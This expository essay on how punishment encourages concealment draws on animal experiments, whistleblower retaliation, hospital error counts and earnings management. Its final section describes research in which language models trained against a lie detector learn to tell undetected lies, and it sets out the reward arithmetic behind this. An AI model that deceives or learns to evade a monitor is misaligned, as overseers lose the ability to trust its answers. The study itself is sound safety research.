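Most of these experiments concern misdeeds such as taking food, rather than lies. Animals cannot be asked to confess, so the results cannot show whether punishment makes them more honest. They can show whether an animal has given up the misdeed or now waits until it is alone, which is a simple form of concealment. Suppose an owner is home half the time and punishes every theft that happens then. A dog that steals at random times will be caught about half the time, but one that steals only when the owner is out will never be caught, however harsh the penalty.

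### Conditions for effective punishment

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. A 1944 experiment by William Estes seemed to support this. Estes stopped rewarding animals for an act they had learned, so that it would die out, and gave some of them electric shocks for performing it. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the shocks made the act die out faster, but that it became more frequent again once the shocks stopped. In a 1966 review of punishment research, Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested instead that the shocks may have become a signal that no reward was coming, so the animals had reason to try again when the shocks stopped.

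Other experiments found lasting effects. In *Punishment*, Solomon (1964) reviewed experiments in which researchers shocked rats, cats and dogs for acts that had previously earned a reward. Shocks of about 0.1 milliamperes only roused the animal or served as a cue. Stronger shocks suppressed the act temporarily, still stronger ones suppressed it partly but permanently, and shocks of around 4 milliamperes could eliminate it permanently. In *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, Epstein (1985) notes that severe or prolonged punishment can have enduring effects, and adds that a single reward also changes behaviour only temporarily.

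Animals can get used to punishment, so a penalty that starts mild and rises slowly tends to work less well than one that starts at full strength. The same problem may arise when a parent begins with a scolding and gets a little harsher after each offence.

The penalty also has to follow the act closely. The psychologist Russell Church (1963) concluded from an earlier review that a shock suppresses an act more when the act causes it than when it comes regardless of what the animal does. Delay weakens that connection. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, rats working for sweet food tolerated stronger shocks when the shocks were delayed. One group of rats was sensitive to punishment even when it was delayed, while the other resisted immediate shocks and was even less deterred by delayed ones. The resistant rats were no keener on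 the food and no less sensitive to pain than the others.

In an experiment with two bars, a shock 24 seconds after an animal pressed its preferred bar did much less to make it switch than an immediate shock did. When a signal filled the gap between the press and the shock, the delayed shock worked about as well as the immediate one. People can use language similarly by telling a child what a late punishment is for. Without that explanation, the child may connect the punishment with whatever they did last, which may be the admission.

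The consistency of punishment also matters, as Caplan (1974) found with 30 hungry pigeons in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*. Grain was available from the start of each trial, but the pigeon had to peck a lit disk before eating. If it went straight for the grain, the equipment took the grain away. Once a pigeon rarely broke the rule, Caplan changed the chance of losing the grain for breaking it to 0, 25, 50 or 75%, or left it at 100%.

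An earlier experiment by Mahoney and Bandura had suggested that such restraint could outlast punishment, because two pigeons kept pecking before they ate for hundreds of trials after the penalty ended. Caplan's pigeons followed the rule less reliably. Those that still faced a 75% chance of punishment followed it better than those that faced a lower chance for about the first 500 trials, after which Caplan could not distinguish the groups. Whatever the later chance of punishment, punishing every violation during training worked better than punishing three in four. These comparisons are rough, because each group had only three birds. Caplan concluded that the pigeons had no inclination to earn their food, and pecked first only because they had lost a meal when they ate without pecking.

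Animals also learn where punishment happens, and an act suppressed in one place can return in another. Neal Miller and colleagues trained rats to run down an alley for food, then used shocks to stop them. The rats started running again in a different but similar alley. Miller took this as evidence that fear carries over to new settings less readily than the attraction of food does. Solomon objected that the comparison was unfair because the rats had practised a whole run towards the food but had never had to make an equally long retreat from the shock.

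### Another way to the reward

Many of the experiments in which punishment wore off gave the animal no other way to get what it wanted, so a hungry rat had to risk a shock or go without food. In 1943, John Whiting and O. H. Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, punished them for using it until they stopped, and then opened a second, safe route. The rats never went back to the first. According to Solomon, even very mild punishment can have long-lasting effects under these conditions.

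Azrin and Holz also recommended providing an alternative to the punished act, which may help explain why mild threats were enough in Aronson and Carlsmith's toy experiment, where every child had other toys to play with. A child who has already peeked is more like the hungry rat, because if admitting it brings the full penalty for peeking, only a lie offers a chance of escape.

Azrin and Holz added that, for punishment to work, the animal must have no way to escape the penalty while continuing the act. They described a rat that received shocks through the metal floor of its cage when it pressed a lever for food. The rat learned to lie on its back, where its fur insulated it from the floor, and went on pressing and eating. It could do this without understanding punishment or trying to deceive anyone.

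### Puppies and forbidden meat

*Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs*, by Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968), reports the clearest experiment on whether animals hold back when the punisher is absent. They gave hungry puppies a choice between horsemeat, which puppies love, and dry laboratory food. Eating the dry food was never punished, but if a puppy went for the meat, the experimenter hit it with a rolled-up newspaper. Some puppies were hit as they reached the meat, others after they had been eating for about five seconds, and others after about 15.

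All three groups learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was in the room. Delaying the punishment made little difference to how easily they learned, so the training alone did not show that timing matters.

The experimenters then left each hungry puppy alone for a short period every day with a large dish of meat and a small amount of dry food. These are the approximate average times before the puppies ate the meat:

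| Timing of the blow in training | Time before eating the meat when alone |
|---|---|
| On reaching the meat | two weeks |
| After 5 seconds of eating | eight days |
| After 15 seconds of eating | three minutes |

A likely explanation is that fear attaches to whatever the animal perceives just before the blow. For puppies in the first group, that was the sight and smell of the meat from close by and the feel of their own approach. The fear therefore returned whenever they approached the dish, whether or not anybody was watching, and turning away relieved it. Puppies in the last group were hit after taking a mouthful of meat, so their fear became attached to eating rather than to approaching, and it returned only once they were already eating.

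Puppies in the last group had still avoided the meat during training, because the experimenter's presence was also an early warning. The late blow had taught them to avoid the meat when the experimenter was there. With the experimenter gone, nothing frightened them when they had to choose whether to eat it.

Puppies hit late tended to show fear during or after the meal, while those hit early resisted for longer but seemed less troubled once they had eaten. Solomon and colleagues compared this with the difference between resisting temptation and feeling guilty. If the comparison holds for people, remorse after a misdeed is a poor sign that punishment has made the next one less likely.

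In an experiment that timed the blows carefully, even the best-trained puppies eventually gave in and ate the forbidden food. Solomon's 1964 review mentions earlier, preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets, and would then starve rather than eat the horsemeat, but the experiment is better evidence.

People usually punish lies late. An owner who comes home to a chewed shoe, or a parent who discovers a lie a day later, is in a worse position than the experimenter who waited 15 seconds. The parent can at least explain the penalty, but the child may not remember the explanation when next tempted to lie.

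### Stealing in the dark

The puppies responded to whether the experimenter was in the room, but dogs can also respond to much smaller differences in the chance of being caught. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues recruited 84 dogs for experiments in which a person told each dog not to take food from the floor, then stayed in the room. The dogs were four times as likely to take the food in the dark as in the light, according to National Geographic (2013), and they took it faster.

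The researchers then lit different parts of the room separately. Light on the food affected the dogs' behavior, but light on the person did not, so the dogs were not simply obeying because they could see somebody. They were also not avoiding brightly lit food in general, since dogs on their own approached it faster than food in the dark. *Dogs may understand human point of view, researcher finds* (2013), a release from the University of Portsmouth, presents the result as evidence that dogs take into account what a human can see.

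An experiment by Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues, in *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, makes that less certain. They put forbidden food in a tunnel where a dog could reach it with a paw. While reaching, the dog could not see the experimenter, but the experimenter might be able to see the paw. The dogs preferred a quiet way of reaching the food to a noisy one, but did not prefer the side of the tunnel that would have hidden the paw. According to Scientific American's *Who's Better at Sneaking Around*, the researchers think dogs judge what a human can see and hear by what they themselves can see and hear.

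More recent work has tried to remove visible cues. In an *iScience* study described by PetBook, dogs had to decide whether to steal food when a familiar sound was the only sign of a person. The researchers concluded that dogs can combine what they have seen and heard to work out what the person might know.

Kaminski's experiment shows that a dog can obey a rule when breaking it seems risky and break it otherwise. The experiment involved no punishment, so it cannot show that punishment taught the dogs to wait for the dark. A dog does not need to understand human minds to behave this way. If it is scolded in the light but not in the dark, ordinary learning is enough to teach it to steal in the dark, just as Miller's rats ran in an alley where they had never received a shock.

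### The guilty look

Many owners believe that dogs do admit their misdeeds. The dog lowers its head, avoids the owner's eyes and tucks in its tail, and the owner concludes that it knows what it has done. Alexandra Horowitz tested this in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009), with 14 dogs and their owners:

1. The owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room.
2. The experimenter either gave the dog the treat or took it away.
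3. The owner came back and heard from the experimenter that the dog had either obeyed or eaten the treat. This was sometimes false.
4. The owner greeted a supposedly obedient dog warmly and scolded a supposedly disobedient one.

The dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The effect was strongest in dogs that had eaten nothing but were scolded anyway. The look was therefore a response to an angry owner rather than evidence that the dog had eaten the treat.

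Owners often say that the look appears before they scold, so other researchers have studied only the greeting. Dog Law Reporter (2012) describes how one such experiment established a rule about food. The owner and the experimenter pretended to eat pieces of hot dog from a plate for 30 seconds, then left it within the dog's reach. If the dog took any in the next 30 seconds, the owner scolded it. Later the dog was left alone with the food, and the owner then had to judge from its greeting whether it had eaten any. Dogs that had eaten did not behave differently from dogs that had not, and once the researchers allowed for what owners already expected, the owners' guesses were no better than chance.

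Another experiment tested whether evidence of the misdeed triggers the guilty look. The experimenter either removed the food or let the dog eat it, and sometimes replaced the food a dog had eaten so that the dog seemed to have obeyed. Neither the dog's conduct nor the missing food clearly affected whether owners reported a guilty look.

An owner who treats the look as an admission will therefore punish on poor evidence. The punishment makes the dog more fearful at the next homecoming, so it looks guiltier to the owner. These results show that owners cannot read guilt from the look, not that dogs never feel it. Solomon's puppies, too, may have been afraid after eating the meat only because they expected a blow.

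### Growls and bites

A dog's growl is often unwelcome, but it is usually a truthful warning that the dog may bite if somebody comes closer or takes its food. Trainers commonly advise owners not to punish growling, because the dog may learn to bite without warning. If they are right, punishing a dog's growls, like punishing a child's admissions, removes a truthful signal without fixing the problem behind it.

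There is reasonable evidence that punishment can suppress a threat display. Siamese fighting fish threaten rivals by spreading their gill covers, and Solomon's review cites an experiment by Adler and Hogan in which electric shocks made them do this less. Punishment can suppress so many other acts that growling would be a surprising exception.

It is harder to show that a dog punished for growling will still bite. Herron, Shofer and Reisner (2009) surveyed 140 owners who had brought dogs to a veterinary clinic with behaviour problems. Of the owners who had hit or kicked their dog for bad behaviour, 43% said it had responded aggressively, and 41% of those who had growled at their dog said the same. This suggests that confrontation can provoke the aggression it is meant to stop. But these dogs already had behaviour problems, and the survey did not track changes in their growling. There seems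 to be no controlled experiment testing whether punishing growls leads to more bites without warning.

Such an experiment would be dangerous, but laboratory research gives a reason to take the trainers seriously. Punishment is least reliable against acts that an animal performs to avoid something unpleasant. In experiments that Solomon reviewed, rats had learned to run to avoid a shock. When experimenters then punished the running with the same kind of shock, the rats at first ran more. A dog that growls because it fears a person's hand is in a similar position if the punishment comes from that hand. The punishment confirms the fear, and the dog still wants the person to go away.

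A strong enough penalty might suppress the bite as well as the growl. The owner cannot tell from fewer growls whether the dog has become calmer or only quieter. It is safer to change how the dog feels about the approaching person, for example by feeding the dog as the person approaches, and to treat the growl as useful information in the meantime.

### Paper wasps with false faces

Some animals seem to punish false signals, which may help keep signals honest. Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* have black markings on their yellow faces, in patterns that vary from wasp to wasp. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale found in *A Socially Enforced Signal of Quality in a Paper Wasp* (2004) that the pattern predicted a wasp's size and dominance. Black pigment takes few resources to produce, so it is not obvious why weak wasps don't all carry the markings of strong ones.

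Tibbetts and Dale used paint to alter the facial patterns of some wasps. They painted others without changing the pattern, to check that the paint itself had no effect. They then put pairs of unfamiliar wasps together to fight. Among the losers, those with altered faces received considerably more aggression from the winner than those with unaltered ones.

A simple calculation shows how this could keep the markings honest. Suppose that a strong-looking face gains a wasp food worth 2 whenever a rival gives way, but that some rivals test it by attacking. A weak wasp loses 10 in such a fight, and a strong one loses 1. If rivals attack with probability t, the face is worth having when

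2(1 − t) > 10t for a weak wasp, or t < 1/6

2(1 − t) > t for a strong wasp, or t < 2/3

If rivals fight one in three wasps whose facial markings signal strength, strong wasps benefit from having the markings and weak wasps are worse off. Fighting harms weak wasps more than strong ones, so the attacks mainly punish false signals even though rivals attack honest and dishonest wasps alike.

In the wasp experiment, unlike those with children and dogs, the penalty falls on the false signal alone. An altered face does not cover up a misdeed, so the misdeed penalty F is zero and all the extra aggression belongs to the lie penalty L. But a wasp cannot change its face in response to a beating, so punishment can affect honesty only through selection over generations, if wasps with false markings leave fewer offspring. The experiment did not measure offspring. Facial markings also may not signal status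 everywhere. Tibbetts and Dale studied wasps in the United States, where people introduced the species. In the species' native range, Cervo and colleagues (2008) in Italy and Green and Field (2011) in Spain found little sign that the markings signaled status.

Selection could also favour a more complete deception. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) traced the aggression towards dishonest wasps to a mismatch between a wasp's face and its behaviour. If rivals punish the mismatch, a weak wasp that also behaved like a strong one might escape punishment. Sievert Rohwer and Frank Rohwer had tried combining false signals with matching behaviour in Harris's sparrows in 1978. High-ranking sparrows have more black on their heads and throats. When the researchers dyed low-ranking birds black, other birds attacked the dyed birds, which did not rise in rank. When they also gave dyed birds testosterone, which made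 them behave more aggressively, the deception worked.

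## Organisations that punish bad news

A child who peeks at a forbidden toy while alone is the only witness, but in a company or hospital, colleagues often know about a misdeed before anyone in charge does. The wrongdoer can admit it, a colleague can report it, and a manager who receives the report can pass it on or bury it. An organisation that punishes any of these people for telling the truth will hear less of it, even if it also punishes lies.

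### What retaliation does to the detection rate

Retaliation is punishment for reporting somebody else's misdeed. Suppose that ten people know about a fraud and that each, independently, has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

With the misdeed penalty F and the lie penalty L both at 10, the fraudster can expect to lose 13 by lying and 10 by admitting the fraud. Suppose the company then fires somebody who reported an earlier fraud, and each witness's chance of reporting falls to 3%. The detection rate drops to 26% and the expected penalty for lying drops to about 5. Lying is now the better choice, even though the official penalties haven't changed. To make admitting the fraud the better choice again, the company would have to raise L from 10 to more than 28.

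A higher L also gives the fraudster a stronger reason to intimidate the witnesses. Keeping the detection rate at 26% instead of 65% saves the fraudster about 8 at the old penalties and 15 at the new ones. Intimidation is another form of the concealment Sanchirico describes.

Managers who receive a report of wrongdoing face a similar calculation. Suppose head office blames managers for every misdeed in their department, so that passing on a report brings a penalty of 10. If burying the report brings a penalty of 20 when head office finds out, and none otherwise, the manager does better to bury it unless head office finds out more than half the time. Reports may also have to pass through several managers. If there are three and each passes on 70% of the reports they receive, about 34% reach head office.

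Head office may also want to keep the news inside the company. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) notes that companies can be reluctant to refer misconduct to the police because of the cost, the bad publicity and the risk of a boycott. It adds that potential whistleblowers may also care whether wrongdoers are penalised. An employee has little reason to risk their job by reporting a colleague who will go unpunished.

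### Who exposed corporate fraud

The most detailed evidence on who speaks up comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who started the chain of events that brought it to light. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

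Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. But employees exposed only 27 cases, even though Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing.

More than a third of the employees who did speak concealed their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment.

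These are the employees' own accounts, and 29% of the named whistleblowers were involved in lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those people had lost their jobs for speaking up inside the company or had gone public in revenge for losing them. The figure also describes people who exposed very large frauds. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a 2017 survey on misconduct in general, in which 44% of those who had reported it experienced retaliation. This could mean ostracism or verbal abuse as well as dismissal.

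The evidence on auditors is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else. The company usually decided to end the relationship, and the auditors who had spoken up did not win significantly more business elsewhere. Journalists, who do not depend on the company for their jobs, did better. Within a year of breaking the story, 18% had moved to a better position, compared with 10% of similar journalists at the same publications, though the 18% figure comes from only 17 journalists.

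Anonymity offers less protection than it seems to. In another survey that Heese and Leonelli cite, 59% of employees thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen or experienced this. People may also overestimate their own courage. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, found that employees considering a hypothetical case underestimate how much retaliation affects real decisions to report. A company that asks its staff whether they would report fraud will therefore get overly optimistic answers, as Talwar and colleagues did when they asked children whether they would own up to a misdeed.

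### Paying people to report

A reward can compensate whistleblowers for retaliation. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In three of the cases in the sample, the whistleblowers had already received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although such cases can take five or ten years.

Since the law applies only to frauds against the government, Dyck and colleagues could compare industries. In health care, where the government pays a large share of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds. In other industries they exposed 14%. Health care differs in other ways, so the researchers checked two alternative explanations:

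- Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger duty to report. But employees in regulated industries as a whole were not significantly more likely to expose a fraud.
- Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what the executives do. Fewer layers did go with more whistleblowing, but allowing for this left the difference between health care and other industries about as large as before.

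Rewards might also attract false accusations, which would create the same problem as an adult disbelieving truthful children. The researchers counted lawsuits that courts dismissed or that ended in small settlements, and found that these made up a smaller share of lawsuits in health care than elsewhere. That is reassuring about shareholder lawsuits, but it is only an indirect check on employees, whose false reports might never lead to one.

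Legal protection seemed to achieve less. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which required companies to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously and strengthened the ban on firing them for it. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little to make up for ostracism or a stalled career, and doesn't help if the exposed company goes bankrupt.

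However, these are shares of a total, and the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so employees could have exposed as many frauds as before while auditors exposed more. The data also end in 2004, which is too soon to judge the law.

### Making a report less costly

Increases in unemployment benefits offer a cleaner test, because they reduce what a whistleblower stands to lose without changing the penalties for the misdeed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) report that after large increases in these benefits in the United States, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties.

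The number of violations rose, which should not have happened if employees had only become readier to complain about trivial matters. The effect was also concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls, as one would expect if fear had kept people quiet. But someone who looked only at the recorded violations would have concluded that these workplaces had become more dangerous.

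Cutting unemployment benefits seems to discourage workers from reporting sexual harassment. The economist Gordon Dahl and a co-author studied harassment complaints after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance programme. The complaints became more than 30% more selective, which suggests that some victims had begun to keep quiet unless they had a strong case.

More reports should eventually mean fewer misdeeds, because people are less likely to misbehave if they expect a colleague to report them. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) tested this using a rule that many US states adopted at different times. The rule forbids employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially in states that adopted it, and the rule accounts for 14% of the decline in the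 rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994.

The fall in fatal injuries is the most persuasive part of the result because it is unlikely to reflect a fall in reporting. An employer can discourage workers from recording a sprained back but can hardly hide a death. However, the rule protected workers who claimed compensation as well as whistleblowers, so employers may have improved safety because injuries had become more expensive. The study supports protecting people who bring bad news, but it does not isolate the effect of protecting those who report a colleague's misconduct.

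Regulators can also encourage reports by publicising their outcomes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, issued press releases about violations with penalties above a certain amount but not about those just below it. Heese and Leonelli used this cut-off to compare counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where a violation did not. They had records of more than a million tips and studied 554 releases between 2003 and 2023.

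Tips from the same industry rose by about 15% after a release, or about 460 additional tips. OSHA carried out about 205 more inspections in the six months after the releases and found 914 more violations. Injury rates were substantially lower over the next two years. The increase in tips lasted only about six months, so a regulator would have to keep publicising its cases.

The press releases telling workers that OSHA listens to whistleblowers worked mainly in states with high union membership. Heese and Leonelli had expected this, since unions reduce the fear of retaliation. The lower injury rates are harder to attribute to the tips, because employers could read the releases too, and earlier research had found that companies improved safety after a press release to avoid trouble with their workers.

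### A low count of errors

Colleagues and managers also decide whether an organisation hears about honest mistakes. A hospital that punishes nurses for medication errors may record fewer errors because nurses take more care or because they stop reporting them.

Amy Edmondson, who researches teams and organisations, came across this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1996 study of eight nursing units at two hospitals. She compared each unit's medication error rate with a survey in which staff described their manager and how well they worked together. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates.

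Edmondson proposed that nurses in these units felt safer talking about mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, interviewed staff and observed the units. Recorded error rates tended to be high in units where this researcher found people open about mistakes. Staff in units with low rates were more likely to describe a manager who blamed people for errors.

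The study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors each one actually made. Differences in patients or drugs might explain part of the pattern. But the independent interviews make the explanation more convincing than it would be with the survey alone.

A small example shows how badly a count can mislead:

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
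| Open unit | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Fearful unit | 60 | 20% | 12 |

If the hospital rewards managers for low counts, the manager of the fearful unit gets the bonus. The manager of the open unit can earn it next year by reacting angrily to the next few reports. If that cuts the share of errors reported to 25%, the count drops to 10, though the nurses handle drugs as before. The unit may make more errors later, because nobody can fix the cause of an error they have not heard about.

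The remedy is to count errors without relying on the people who stand to lose from the count. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) point out in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* that official inspection records miss labour violations when workers do not complain, so they surveyed retail and food-service workers directly about the violations they had experienced and the complaints they had made. A hospital can similarly have someone from outside the unit review a sample of patients' charts. It can also exempt people from punishment if they promptly report an unintentional error, as aviation authorities do for pilots.

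### Two ways to reach a profit target

Investors also punish companies for bad news. When a company's profit falls short of analysts' forecasts, its share price is likely to drop, and executives who own shares or options lose money. That loss is the misdeed penalty F, although missing a forecast is not really a misdeed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased the penalties for false accounts but did not reduce this loss.

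An executive who wants to avoid it can manipulate profit in two ways. One is to change accruals, the entries that record income and costs in a different period from the one in which money changes hands. Many accruals are estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. The other is to change real business decisions, for example by cutting advertising or postponing maintenance. Suppose a company needs a profit of $10 million to reach its target but has earned only $8 million. All figures are in millions of dollars:

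| | Honest accounts | Accruals changed | Business decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bills that customers are expected not to pay | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Advertising | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Other costs | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Profit | 8 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle version, the company pretends to expect more customers to pay. An auditor can challenge the estimate by comparing it with earlier years, and when the customers do not pay, the missing $2 million will reduce a later year's profit. In the last column, every figure is true, including the reduced advertising spending of $3 million, so an auditor has nothing to correct. But investors may take the $10 million as a sign of how well the business is doing, when the company reached it by giving up future sales.

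Producing too much can have the same effect. If a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and makes a million units, each unit carries $10 of those costs. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries $8. A company that sells a million units either way can report $2 million less in costs for the year by making the larger number, because the other $2 million is counted in the value of its unsold goods.

In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for both kinds of earnings management in the accounts of 8,157 US companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated each company's normal accruals for each year from its revenue, property and industry, and treated the difference from the actual figure as a sign of manipulation. They did the same for cash flow, production costs and spending that managers can easily cut, such as advertising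 and research.

Manipulation through accruals increased until 2002 and then declined significantly, mainly because companies made fewer adjustments that raised profit. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining over the longer run but was higher after the Act. The researchers found the same shift among companies with the most obvious motive to manipulate, such as those that had narrowly avoided a loss or beaten analysts' forecasts by a cent per share or less.

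Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies changed methods because manipulation through business decisions is harder to detect. This is consistent with a 2005 survey they quote, in which 80% of executives said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant losing a little value.

The earlier arithmetic can reproduce this shift. Suppose the executive loses 10 by reporting the missed target and 6, in future profits and bonuses, by cutting advertising. If auditors detect a quarter of false accruals, and a caught executive loses L on top of the 10 for the missed target, then with L at 10 the average penalty for changing the accruals is 5, the smallest loss of the three. Raising L to 30 doubles that penalty to 10. The executive then cuts the advertising, because a loss of 6 is smaller than the 10 that either lying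 or reporting the miss would bring. The higher penalty stops the false accruals but doesn't get the missed target reported. Like the Ecuadorian firms that reported higher costs when the tax authority exposed their revenue, the company has switched to something harder to check.

### Other explanations for the shift

Whether the Act caused this is uncertain. It came during the scandals, when auditors, investors and regulators were paying more attention, and Cohen and colleagues decline to attribute the change to the law alone. All large US companies came under the Act at about the same time, so there was no comparison group like the unaudited taxpayers in Denmark.

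The timing also raises doubts, because real manipulation was already unusually high in 2000 and 2001, before the Act passed. Part of the increase must therefore have another cause. Accrual manipulation peaked in those years, so some decline afterwards would be unsurprising. The peak coincided with a rise in stock-option pay, which rewarded executives for a high share price. But the decline remained after the researchers controlled for executive pay and economic growth.

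Alternatively, the measures may pick up something other than manipulation. Srivastava (2019), in *Improving the measures of real earnings management*, points out that the measures compare a company's costs with those of its industry, even though companies with different strategies have different costs. A discount retailer that never advertises much can look as though it has cut its advertising to raise profit. A shift in the mix of companies or in how they compete could explain a change in the measures after 2002, though strategies that stayed the same could not.

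Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with different samples, definitions and statistical models, and extended it beyond 2005. Their findings supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some of these choices, and they had only mixed success replicating the original results. They also found that companies substituted one method for the other less after the Act than before. One might have expected more substitution if the Act had pushed companies from accruals to business decisions.

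The shift is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than the false costs in Ecuador. If the shift did happen, it was expensive. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the increase in real manipulation reduced companies' value and that investors seemed slow to recognise it. A false estimate of unpaid bills usually corrects itself within a year or so, when the customers fail to pay. But cancelled research or neglected maintenance can cost a company much more than the profit it was meant to add.

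## Language models trained with a lie detector

An experimenter who trains a language model can set the reward for a lie, the penalty for a caught lie and how many lies a detector catches, and can then count every lie the trained model tells. Laske's experiments with fines offered people a similar choice, but an audit always exposed a lie, so making a lie more convincing did not help. A model in training, by contrast, can try thousands of lies and repeat the ones the detector misses.

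Cundy and Gleave used this to test whether a lie detector makes a model more honest or more evasive. They were interested in this because developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, who may prefer a lie they don't notice to an unwelcome truth. Experts notice more lies but cost more. A cheaper scheme is to build a detector from a few expert judgments and have the experts review only the answers it flags.

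### From pairs of answers to rewards

Cundy and Gleave had language models write 65,000 scenarios. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one scenario, a fault has made an AI-powered app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incidents. In other scenarios, the lie exaggerates a success or invents a fact rather than hiding a misdeed.

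They then went through these steps, mostly with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

1. They trained a detector on 5% of the pairs, using the model's activations about halfway through its layers. They kept another 5% for the final test.
2. They ran the detector on the remaining 58,500 pairs and gave each answer a reward: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. A truthful answer that the detector wrongly flagged still earned 1, on the assumption that an expert would clear it.
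3. They used the rewards to simulate a rater who chooses between the two answers in each pair.
4. They trained the model briefly on the chosen answers, which gave them a starting model, and then trained that model further by one of two methods.

In step 3, the chance that the rater prefers the lie is

e^(reward for the lie) / (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth))

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a caught one. (The original paper puts the second figure at 5%, but 12% follows from the formula and matches *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, the organisation where Cundy and Gleave work.)

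### Learning from attempts and learning from pairs

One of the two methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward in its group. Cundy and Gleave used groups of eight answers to the same question. Suppose that four answers are true, two are lies that the detector misses and two are lies that it catches. The average reward is 0.75. GRPO subtracts that average from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.09.

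| Answer | Number in the group | Reward | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Undetected lie | 2 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Caught lie | 2 | −1 | −1.61 |

Training makes the true answers slightly more likely and the undetected lies much more likely, so later groups will contain more undetected lies. Once half of the answers are undetected lies and the rest are true, the average score is 1.5 and the true answers score below it, so training makes them less likely.

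GRPO needs a score for answers that nobody has labelled, so Cundy and Gleave first trained a reward model on the simulated rater's choices. They did not use the detector in training after the labelling. The language model was therefore trained only on the reward model's approximation of the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, and anything it learned about evading the detector came through that approximation.

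The other method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, needs neither a reward model nor any attempts. It works through the labelled pairs and, in its basic form, adjusts the model to increase

β × [log(chosen now / chosen at the start) − log(rejected now / rejected at the start)]

where "chosen" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The model learns which of two ready-made answers to favour, but it never tries out a lie of its own.

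With GRPO, the KL penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the model close to the starting model, which in this case seldom lied. In theory, the policy with the best balance of reward and divergence multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by e^(difference in reward / β). A lie that passes earns 1 more than the truth. Suppose that the starting model tells such lies 1% of the time and the truth otherwise:

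| β | Increase in the odds of lying | Share of lies under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 60% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 7% |

A strong KL penalty can therefore keep a model honest even though lies that the detector misses still earn more reward than the truth. The table's values of β do not apply directly to the experiment, because the reward model's scores had a different scale and training may not reach the best policy.

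### How often the models lied

Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the labelled pairs, but in fewer than 25% when it caught over 80%. The change was more gradual with DPO, whose models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates and, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, never in more than 65%, even with the weakest detectors.

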